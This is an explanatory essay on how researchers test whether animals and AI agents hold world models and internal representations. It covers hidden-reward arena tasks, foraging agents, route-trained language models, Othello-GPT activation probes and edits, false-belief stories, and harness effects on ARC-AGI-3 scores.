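We can't be sure that the game with the imaginary juice was new to Kanzi, because no one knows everything he learned in four decades among people. Researchers who train an artificial agent themselves can know its whole history. If they never hide a reward during training, the first hidden reward in the test is the agent's first. Among the animal studies, the one that tracked bat pups from their first flight outdoors came closest to having such a complete history.

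Researchers can also save a copy of the agent before the test and start every trial from that copy, so that nothing it learns in one trial affects the next. This lets them run thousands of first trials on the same agent, whereas an animal has only one. They can also start two copies from the same moment with one difference between them. For example, one copy of an artificial squirrel might see a nut go under pot 2 while the other sees it go under pot 3. If everything else is the same, including any random numbers that influence the agent's actions, any later difference in behaviour must come from what the copies saw.

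Testing several copies of one network does not increase the number of agents sampled, because another network trained on the same tasks from a different random start may behave differently.

Experimenters lose much of their control over the subject's history when they test language models. These models learn from an enormous amount of text, which may include the test, the right answers and papers that dispute what the answers mean. Their memory is also harder to locate. A model may keep only the text that the surrounding software passes back to it between steps, so the test results depend partly on that software.

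In *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2025) argue that researchers should study AI agents like other behaving systems, by observing them, disturbing them and interpreting what they do, in addition to scoring their performance. Much of the work on simulated agents already borrows its tasks from animal psychology.

### Hidden rewards in a virtual arena

In the Animal-AI environment, an agent moves around a three-dimensional virtual arena, collects green and yellow rewards and avoids red zones. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a testbed of 900 configurations in ten levels, one of which covers object permanence and working memory. In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested object permanence by giving each artificial agent 4,202 tasks, including 1,830 in which a reward went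 out of sight. Thirty children aged four to seven played 51 of the tasks with a hand-held controller.

There were three kinds of test. In one, a reward fell into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor, and the agent had to drop into the right hole. In another, it fell into one of three walled areas, or "cups", and the agent had to climb the right ramp. In the third, which Voudouris and colleagues adapted from a study of chicks, the reward rolled to one side and ended up behind a wall. Each test had a control version with a similar layout, in which the reward stayed visible.

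The tests complement each other because shortcuts that work on some fail on others. An agent could solve the first two by going to where it last saw the reward, but this fails in the rolling tasks where the lights go out while the reward is still halfway between the two sides. Going behind the largest wall would solve many of the rolling tasks, but that rule is useless with three equal cups or a floor full of holes.

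Voudouris and colleagues also implemented a rival explanation as a program. Their rule follower approaches any reward it can see, avoids red zones, goes round walls and remembers nothing. They could run this agent, which lacks the representation, through every task, whereas researchers who test animals can only estimate how an animal without it would behave.

The learning agents used either PPO or Dreamer-v3. PPO is model-free, which means it adjusts the agent's policy directly and has no component for predicting the environment. Dreamer-v3 learns a world model and uses its predictions to choose actions. Five agents of each type trained on different sets of tasks. PPO 1 and Dreamer 1 practised only the basic skills, such as walking round obstacles, while Dreamer 3 also practised all the control tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agents passed.

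| Agent | Basic skills | Holes: visible / hidden | Cups: visible / hidden | Rolling: visible / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 34 | 9 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 7 / 3 |
| Rule follower | 99 | 58 / 4 | 42 / 11 | 68 / 49 |
| PPO 1 | 75 | 28 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 12 / 0 |
| Dreamer 1 | 80 | 44 / 4 | 4 / 2 | 13 / 7 |
| Dreamer 3 | 18 | 70 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 41 / 21 |
| Children | 99 | 71 / 69 | 47 / 61 | 71 / 68 |

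Children did about as well with hidden holes as with visible ones, while Dreamer 3 fell from 70% to 6%. Dreamer 3 had practised the visible tasks but had never met the hidden ones, so novelty could account for some of what looks like a failure to remember the reward. Dreamer 1 allows a fairer comparison because it had practised neither. It passed 44% of the visible tasks and 4% of the hidden ones.

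Even this result does not show that Dreamer 1 forgot where the reward was. If trials were split equally among the three numbers of holes, an agent that entered a hole at random would be right about 15% of the time, so Dreamer 1 probably often failed to enter any hole. It had learned to approach rewards it could see, and may have had no reason to act once no reward was visible. The cup results provide even less evidence about memory, since both Dreamer agents failed when the reward was visible.

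The rolling tasks show why random movement is a poor baseline. Random agents passed 3% of the hidden versions, but the rule follower passed 49% without memory, presumably because it often came across the reward while walking round a wall. The children's 68% is therefore much weaker evidence of object permanence than a comparison with the random agents would suggest. Their scores with the hidden holes, where the rule follower passed only 4%, are much better evidence.

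Voudouris and colleagues conclude that only the children showed robust object permanence, and limit the claim to the training they used, which was at most ten million steps. The results leave open what later agents can do. Dreamer-v3 has a built-in world model, so the results also show that having one does not guarantee that an agent can handle hidden objects.

Researchers can also check a test by building agents whose abilities they already know. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes 30 synthetic agents made for an object-permanence battery. Some had object permanence but a serious weakness elsewhere. Others, called "fraudsters", lacked object permanence but behaved in sophisticated ways that could pass for it. If a method cannot tell these two types apart, researchers should not trust it with an agent whose make-up is unknown.

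### Foraging agents that seem to plan

Short tasks like these leave little room for planning. An agent that has to survive for thousands of steps can benefit from remembering where it has been and deciding where to go next. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) found that trained agents traded off travel time against the food left in a patch, much as animals do. But an agent can decide when to leave a patch without knowing where the other patches are.

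Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, describe a harder task called ForageWorld. The agent moves through a world of 96 by 96 squares but sees only the area around it. It has to find food and water, sleep and escape predators. Food is in scattered patches that run down as the agent eats and refill slowly. When the agent dies, it starts again in a new world, so it cannot survive by memorising one layout.

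The agents were recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, trained with PPO. Nothing in their training rewarded planning or required a model of the environment. In each new world, they first looped out from the starting point and back, in a new direction each time. Later they moved mostly between food patches they had already found. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these return visits and found that the agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches that had yielded more food. Agents without memory did not survive for long.

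These choices are good evidence that the agents kept track of several patches. To look for planning, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained a decoder that accurately predicted an agent's future position from its internal state at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. They call this a strong indicator of planning, but note that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is planning or following a simple rule moment by moment.

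Some of the decoder's success could have a simpler explanation than planning. An agent walking steadily north will probably be farther north in 50 steps, whether or not it has a destination. The decoder should therefore be compared with a prediction based on the agent's present position, direction and habits. If the internal state predicts turns that these do not, the case for planning is much stronger. The researchers had trained the agents to report their own position relative to the start, so their ability to do path integration was expected, but their memory for patches was a surprise.

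Copying an agent would allow a cleaner test of what it remembers. Once the agent has set off for a distant patch, a researcher could make two copies and remove the patch from one copy's world before it comes into view. If memory guides the agent, both copies should walk to the same place. To test for planning, the researcher could instead let only one copy discover a second bridge, then let both see that the bridge on their usual route is gone. Only the copy that found the second bridge would have a reason to change course at once.

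### Do different routes lead to the same corner?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained language models that gave nearly perfect directions in Manhattan. Each training example was a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, north, east". The models never saw a map. One model trained on the shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed the length of each street to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

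A common way to test a game-playing model is to check whether its next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show that a program can pass this test almost every time without any information about the board. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because few positions have a full column.

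They therefore look at longer continuations. Two routes that end at the same corner, with the same destination still ahead, leave the same journeys open. A model with a consistent street map should treat them alike. For two such routes, s₁ and s₂,

compression score = 1 if the model accepts after s₂ every continuation it accepts after s₁, and 0 otherwise,

where "accepts" means that the model gives each turn a probability above 0.01. The researchers sample continuations, since they cannot try them all, and average the score over many pairs of routes. A second measure, distinction recall, uses routes that end at different corners. It is the share of telling continuations, legal from one corner but not from the other, that the model accepts only where they are legal.

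The researchers also tested detours. At each turn, there was a fixed chance that they would replace the model's choice with a randomly chosen legal turn, and the model had to continue from there. Quanta Magazine described this as blocking streets, but the researchers did not close any.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid trips, no detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% chance | 75% chance |
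|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with "traffic" | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

All three models chose a legal next turn nearly every time, so the usual check would not have distinguished them. The model that scored 69% in the first row seems to have failed on most of the trips that had a detour. The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about two trips in three would have none (0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68).

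However, the third model handled detours very well, so the collapse was not a general property of language models trained on directions. Its training routes approached corners from every side, whereas a model trained only on efficient routes gets few examples of being in the wrong place. The third model also had about 39 times as much training text as the first, but the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation, because the second model had about 14 times as much as the first and handled detours no better.

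Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the third model's routes, and it had streets running in impossible directions and passing over one another. As a control, they randomly changed turns in correct routes, as often as the model made errors. The map they drew from these routes was much closer to the real one. Occasional random errors by a model with the right map therefore don't explain the third model's mistakes.

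A low compression score is harder to interpret. In the data with "traffic", a route that goes around an avenue suggests that the avenue is slow, so even an ideal predictor might continue two routes to the same corner differently. The measure is also strict. Suppose a tester samples 30 continuations of 40 turns each and fails a pair of routes for a single disagreement. If disagreements occurred independently on about one turn in 1,700, the model would score only 0.5.

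A later re-examination of the taxi model, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), supports part of this concern. The model's compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167 as the researchers moved the goal farther away, although its internal activity still identified the corner where the two routes met in 99.8% of conditions. Illegal moves also became more frequent with distance. The low scores therefore reflect a real fault, but evidently the model had more trouble keeping track of its position over many turns than identifying the corner.

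Other researchers have raised the scores by changing the training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, and reports a compression score of 0.71. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that training a model to predict several turns at once improved both compression and its handling of detours. The 2024 results therefore apply to the networks tested and the way they were trained.

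A model can also represent the rules of a problem yet be unable to reach a goal. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) tested language models on block-stacking puzzles with up to five more blocks than in training. Models trained on uniform random walks solved none of the 261 puzzles, but their internal activity indicated fairly well which moves were valid. A tester who counted only solved puzzles would have missed what these models had learned about the rules.

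### Which structure a model falls back on

A network may use its knowledge of an environment only for the task it trained on. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines how networks learn something new. A few examples fit many possible rules, and a learner's tendency to favor some of those rules over others is called its inductive bias. A network that has learned the structure of an environment should favor rules that fit that structure.

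Their simplest case is a counter that moves along a row of up to five positions. The network receives only the moves (left, right or stay). Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers give every position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network a little further on 100 examples. If one example labels "right, right, left" as 1, a network that relies on positions should also label "right, stay" as 1, although the sequences look different.

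The researchers repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, and each time compare the network's answers f(x) to sequences it has not seen labelled. They calculate

respecting state = P(f(x) = f(y) | x and y end in the same state),

distinguishing state = 1 − P(f(x) = f(y) | x and y end in different states),

and rescale both so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. A network needs to do well on both, since one that always answers 0 would respect state perfectly and distinguish nothing.

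Vafa and colleagues applied the same test to Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. Two openings taken at random from the researchers' game records rarely reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could pass just by tracking which moves had occurred. To rule this out, the researchers used only openings made up of the same ten moves in different orders.

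They compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same design. The results below are for the row of five positions and for Othello. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and an LSTM is an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time.

| Network | Row: respects / distinguishes | Othello: respects / distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.84 |
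| Transformer, trained | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 / 0.72 | 0.44 / 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.61 |

On the row, training clearly helped the LSTM and helped the transformer somewhat. In Othello, the trained transformer was no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. Yet the networks' preferred Othello moves were legal about 90% of the time.

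Vafa and colleagues found a likely explanation for the Othello result. Different boards can allow the same next moves, and telling them apart does little to help a network that learns only to predict moves. All the networks gave more similar answers for two boards with the same legal moves than for two boards with different legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. It seems to have kept as much information about the board as its original task required.

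The test shows what information a network uses by default when it learns, which is less than all the information it contains. Activation probes can read the board from some Othello networks, but brief further training may not use that information. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks that did better on their test were better at learning other facts about the board, such as which colour had more discs. What a network uses by default therefore matters to anyone who wants to use it for something new.

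### Kepler, Newton and the orbits

The best-known part of the 2025 study is about planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). Johannes Kepler could predict orbits too, by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and applied to much else. It gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r as

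F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, it should need few examples to learn to predict the force. The researchers showed it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

In a larger experiment, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. When they ran it on the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems, it produced five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its own mass, so the network might have failed for lack of information. To address this, the researchers included two true force values from every test system in the training data. The program did find Newton's law with a comparison model that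 received the true masses, positions and velocities.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. The network started with no information about which bins were neighbours and had learned this only roughly by the end of training. It could hardly work out a force that depends on distance when it could not measure distance accurately.

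Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to make the networks robust, and varied how many past positions each network received. When a network received 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the force was almost perfectly readable (0.999) and the ellipse less so. The networks given more positions made better predictions and had apparently learned something closer to Kepler's model, which suited the task.

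There is a simple reason why two positions should lead to force. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² a(t),

where a is the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by its mass. The first two terms only continue the present motion in a straight line. To predict the bend in the orbit, a network that sees just two positions must calculate the acceleration or something equivalent.

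This works because Liu and colleagues gave the sun the same mass in every system. In the original data, the mass varied tenfold and could not be worked out from two positions. The networks in the reply therefore solved an easier problem, and they were not given the same test of learning from a few examples. The reply still matters because Vafa and colleagues have to name a structure before they can test for it, and a network that fails the test for Newton's model may have learned Kepler's.

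In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says the study tested whether such systems have so far made the leap from predictions to world models, not whether they can. Read this way, the two papers are largely compatible. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), which discusses both of the Vafa studies, observes that different ways of testing for a world model can lead to different conclusions. A report that a network "has a world model" therefore means little unless it specifies which structure the researchers tested for and how.

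### Stories the model may have read

Language models can take tests in words, so it is easy to give them tests designed for children. In one well-known story, a person finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that holds popcorn, and the child has to say what the person thinks is in it. The right answer is chocolate. A child who says popcorn has not considered that the person cannot see inside.

A language model may have read an existing false-belief story many times, along with its answer. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski addressed this in a 2024 study by having an assistant who did not know his hypothesis write 40 new stories. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do. A model cannot recite a memorised answer to a new story, but it could still recognise the type of story and give the usual type of answer.

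Tomer Ullman tested for this in 2023 by changing a detail that reverses the correct answer. In his version the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but failed the altered ones, often answering as if the person still had a false belief. A model that tracks what the person can see should pass both versions, while one that only recognises the type of story should pass just the original.

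A model may fail the altered story for more than one reason. It may have missed the word "transparent" or may not connect it with seeing. *Understanding Large Language Models* points out that a model which learns only from language has never seen a transparent bag. A tester can check for this problem by first asking whether the person can see what is in the bag. If the model answers yes but then answers that she believes the bag holds chocolate, it is having trouble with belief or repeating the familiar answer, rather than failing to understand that the bag is see-through.

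GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so their results do not show how current models would perform. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models match humans on many tests of this kind but that simple changes to the format can still disrupt their performance. This general finding does not settle how a particular 2026 model would answer the story of the transparent bag. Even a correct answer would be weak evidence, because Ullman's alterations have been public since 2023 and later models may have been trained on them. Testers need new alterations, preferably ones they have never published.

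*Agentic Large Language Models* also warns that a model may correctly predict what somebody believes and then not act accordingly. The bonobos that pointed more for a partner who had not seen the treat passed a test of whether they act on what a partner knows. To test a language model similarly, a researcher could have it work with a partner who missed an important change to a shared file. The model would pass if it mentioned the change without being asked, and did so less often when the partner had seen it.

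### When the memory is outside the model

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, avoids familiar stories by using newly designed games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The main set of games is separate from the public ones, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, though it may have been trained on similar games.

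A language model plays a game through a harness, the software that shows it the game, relays its moves and controls which parts of its history it can see. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's system, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

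| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's. These scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is large at every level. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from what the harness preserved and how.

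An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

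The two harnesses measure different things, so neither gives the single correct score. The standard one tests whether a model can work out for itself what is worth writing down, under the same conditions for every company's models. The other tests how well a model plays using the memory its maker designed for it. Comparisons between models require the same harness. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had played with the standard harness.

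A low score in the standard harness is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot form a world model, because it may have worked out the rules of a game and lost them before the next move. The high scores are much more informative. With OpenAI's harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, so it was not winning by trying every possible action. ARC Prize cautions that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and does not claim that succeeding at them amounts to general intelligence.

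Memory outside the model is useful to researchers because they can sometimes read it. Astra's notes recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote programs to simulate moving guards in a maze and to check its predictions against what happened. These notes and programs describe how the game responds to actions, so they have the content of a world model in the strict sense.

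A model could write accurate notes and still ignore them when it plays. To test whether the notes guide its play, a researcher could copy a game in progress and swap two controls in one copy's notes. The standard harness would suit this test better, because hidden reasoning might otherwise preserve the correct controls outside the notes. If the model relies on its notes, it should press the wrong control in the altered copy, see an unexpected result and correct the entry, while in the other copy it plays on as before.

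## Checking the inference against what is inside

Astra's notes were easy to read because the harness stored them as text. Most of what an agent represents is in the activity of its brain or network, which takes special methods to read. Once researchers can read it, they may also be able to change it. If they could find a squirrel's record of the nut and change it from pot 2 to pot 3 without touching the pots, where the squirrel looked next would show whether that record guides its search.

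### Place cells and replay

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported the first place cells, in the rat's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. Since each cell fires mainly in its own spot, a researcher who records many of them at once can work out where the rat is. Suppose cell i fires on average fᵢ(x) times a second at place x, and fires nᵢ times in a short interval τ. If the cells fire randomly and independently at these rates, then

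P(observed firing | rat at x) ∝ Π fᵢ(x)^nᵢ × exp(−τ fᵢ(x)).

For example, one cell might fire ten times a second at the left end of a track and once a second at the right end, while another does the reverse. If the first cell fires twice and the second stays silent, this pattern is 100 times as probable at the left end as at the right.

Li and colleagues define a world model as covering only the current state, and they count place cells as an example. But activity that tracks the rat's present position is weak evidence of a map, because a map also has to include places where the rat is not. The rat could get its position from path integration or a familiar view without knowing how to reach anywhere else.

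Better evidence comes from place cells when a rat pauses. They sometimes fire in rapid succession, in the same order as they would if the rat were running along a path. Neuroscientists call this replay, though in 2010 Anoopum Gupta and colleagues reported sequences that followed routes through a maze that their rats had never run.

In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster tested whether such sequences are related to where a rat goes next. Their rats looked for food in an open arena with 36 small wells. The food was in the same "home" well on every other trip and in an unpredictable well on the trips in between. Before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in a sequence that led from where it stood to the home well and resembled the route it then took, even when the combination of start and goal was new to the rat. Rats in the sunburst maze could have found the right path just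 by heading for a lamp, which would not require activity that represents the places in between.

Other results make it less likely that replay is simply the rat's plan. In 2021 Anna Gillespie and colleagues recorded brain activity in rats running a maze where the rewarded arm changed from time to time. Replay mostly represented places that had been rewarding earlier and places the rats had not visited recently, and it did not predict where they would go next. Replay may help rats store memories more than choose routes.

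To find out whether rats need replay, Shantanu Jadhav, Loren Frank and colleagues interrupted it in a 2012 experiment. Rats ran on a track shaped like a W, and earned food by going from the middle arm to one outer arm, back to the middle, and then to the other outer arm. Replay tends to occur during ripples, brief bursts of fast electrical activity in the hippocampus. Whenever the equipment detected a ripple, it sent a pulse into the rat's brain that cut the ripple short. When leaving the middle arm, where they had to remember which side they had just visited, these rats turned the wrong way more often than rats that received the pulses slightly later, after the ripple. Cutting ripples short caused no such trouble on the way back to the middle, which is always the same choice.

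The place cells of the treated rats still fired in their usual spots, so the rats needed more than their present position to choose the right arm. However, the pulses cut ripples short regardless of which path the ripples represented, so the experiment shows that rats need something in the ripples, but not that they follow the replayed path. In 2020, Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and colleagues came closer to showing that the content matters. They used light to activate particular place cells in mice running along a virtual corridor. When the researchers activated the cells for the rewarded spot, the mice licked for the reward in the wrong place.

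Rodents therefore very probably represent places they are not in, and use these representations to decide what to do. It is less clear that they have a map in the strict sense, because a rat could produce most of these sequences if it had stored only which places are next to each other, with no record of distance or direction.

### How an activation probe works

Researchers can record every number inside an artificial network, whereas neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of a rat's neurons. But it is hard to know what the numbers mean. An activation probe is a classifier that researchers train to read a variable from these numbers.

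In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used activation probes on Othello-GPT, a small language model they had trained to predict legal Othello moves from 20 million randomly played games. The training data contained only lists of moves, with no board and no rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorised games could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

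To look for a board inside the network, the researchers recorded its activity x after each move, and labelled each recording with the true state of a tile: black, white or empty. They trained a classifier on 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. The simplest type, a linear probe, multiplies the numbers in x by fixed weights, adds them up and turns the totals into probabilities:

P(state of the tile) = softmax(Wx).

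They then repeated everything with an untrained network. This comparison matters because even random connections preserve some information about the moves, and a classifier can use it.

The linear probes were wrong about more than 20% of tiles, not much better than the 27–29% for the untrained network. When the researchers gave the classifier an extra layer, so that it could combine the numbers in more complicated ways, its error rate fell to 1.7%. With the untrained network, it stayed at about 26%. The researchers concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in a complicated form.

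Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the form is simple after all, and that the linear probes had been looking for the wrong variable. The network keeps track of whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Then

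colour of the disc = m × t,

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add m and t but cannot multiply them. When Nanda and colleagues asked for "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of the colours, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%. A failed activation probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a representation, much as a failed behavioural test is weak evidence that an animal does.

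### Why decoding does not show use

A successful activation probe can also mislead. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, imagine that Othello-GPT stores only the list of moves. A classifier might recover the list from the network's activity, learn the rules of Othello during its own training and compute the board by itself. The board would then be in the classifier rather than the network. The comparison with the untrained network counts against this, since a classifier that could compute the board by itself should have done better on that network. But the network might also contain the board and never use it, as may be true of the neuron that predicted whether Amazon reviewers were pleased.

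To test for use, researchers change the activity and watch what the network does next. Li and colleagues began with an unfinished game and recorded which moves Othello-GPT predicted. They picked a tile, say a white disc, and adjusted the activity in small steps until the activation probe read the disc as black:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board and α sets the size of the step. They then let the network finish its calculation. The adjustment had to be repeated at each later layer, because the network otherwise began to restore the original disc from activity that they had not changed.

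If the network uses the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered one. Li and colleagues counted each legal move it left out and each illegal move it included as an error. Measured against the altered board, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is more impressive because memorised games could not supply the right moves for a board that never occurs. It also makes mere damage to the network an unlikely explanation, since we would expect a damaged network to make more errors.

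Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply by adding a fixed set of numbers to Othello-GPT's activity. These numbers were the direction that their linear probe associated with "mine" or "yours", and adding them reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty". The model then made moves that suited the false board. So its state meets the definition of an internal representation, because it carries information about the board, guides the model's moves and can be wrong.

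The board does not explain everything the network does, though. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few tiles are empty, most of them are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut that needs less information. It still responded to edits of the board late in the game, with an average of only 0.11 errors, so it seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

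Othello-GPT is also a small network with one task. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game and found that they learned very similar features of the board. The finding therefore extends beyond one network, but it still concerns a game with exact rules and a board that researchers can calculate at every move.

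### A language model's map of a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a similar comparison with GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose language model. The model had to move to a goal through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with walls in the way. Its instructions included the whole grid, so it did not need to remember anything hidden. It reasoned in words before each step.

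The model seemed competent from its behaviour. Larger grids and more walls made it choose worse moves, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no detectable difference. Its one odd weakness was moving towards a key that opened nothing, which was present in some grids. It picked up the key on 17% of trips, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key.

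Arghal and colleagues tried to recover the model's representation of the grid from activity in a middle layer, recorded just before the model began to reason. They trained a classifier to predict, from this activity and a square's coordinates, whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The classifier was right about roughly 70% of squares. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but was much less precise about walls. A linear classifier was right about only 39% of squares on grids where the first classifier reached 76%.

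The researchers could then ask whether the model's bad moves were good moves according to its internal map. Behaviour alone cannot answer this question.

| Size of grid | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
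| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 82.5% of moves were best on the decoded map, and so were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many of the model's failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

But the 57.9% needs a baseline. In the mazes with only one route, one move in four is best, so a map that recommended moves at random would match a quarter of the model's errors. The decoded map matched 37%, which is only a little better. On grids with few walls it matched 88%, but several moves there are often equally good, so a random map would also do better.

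The first two columns show a more serious problem. If the model acted on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the real grid, but at every size they fit the real grid at least slightly better. The classifier may have missed some of what the model represented. Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing one position for the agent and one for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several likely positions for each, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions makes more moves count as correct even if the positions are wrong. A fair comparison would use the same number of positions, scattered at random around the true ones.

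The classifier's accuracy fell from about 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards, while a second decoder's accuracy at predicting the model's next move rose from 42% to 66%. The model may use its map of the grid while it reasons and then keep mainly the decision. Researchers who looked only at the later activity would have underestimated how well the model represents the grid.

Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves with activation patching. They took activity from a run in which the agent or goal was elsewhere and inserted it into the current run. Replacing a single layer's activity at the point where the classifier had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced all layers at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. Replacing all the activity produced by the grid is close to showing the model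 a different grid, so it reveals little about an internal map. Arghal and colleagues therefore leave open whether the decoded map causes the model's moves, a question that was also open for the Othello model before researchers edited its internal board.

### Whether behaviour or the inside should come first

In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) argues that AI researchers have relied too much on behaviour since 1950, when Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether their conversation can pass for human. By that standard, a system that reasons its way to an answer and one that looks it up are equally intelligent. Konigsberg argues that better behavioural tests won't help, because the problem is what researchers accept as evidence. He compares the situation to psychology before the late 1950s, when most psychologists refused to study inner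 processes. He would keep behavioural tests but stop treating them as sufficient.

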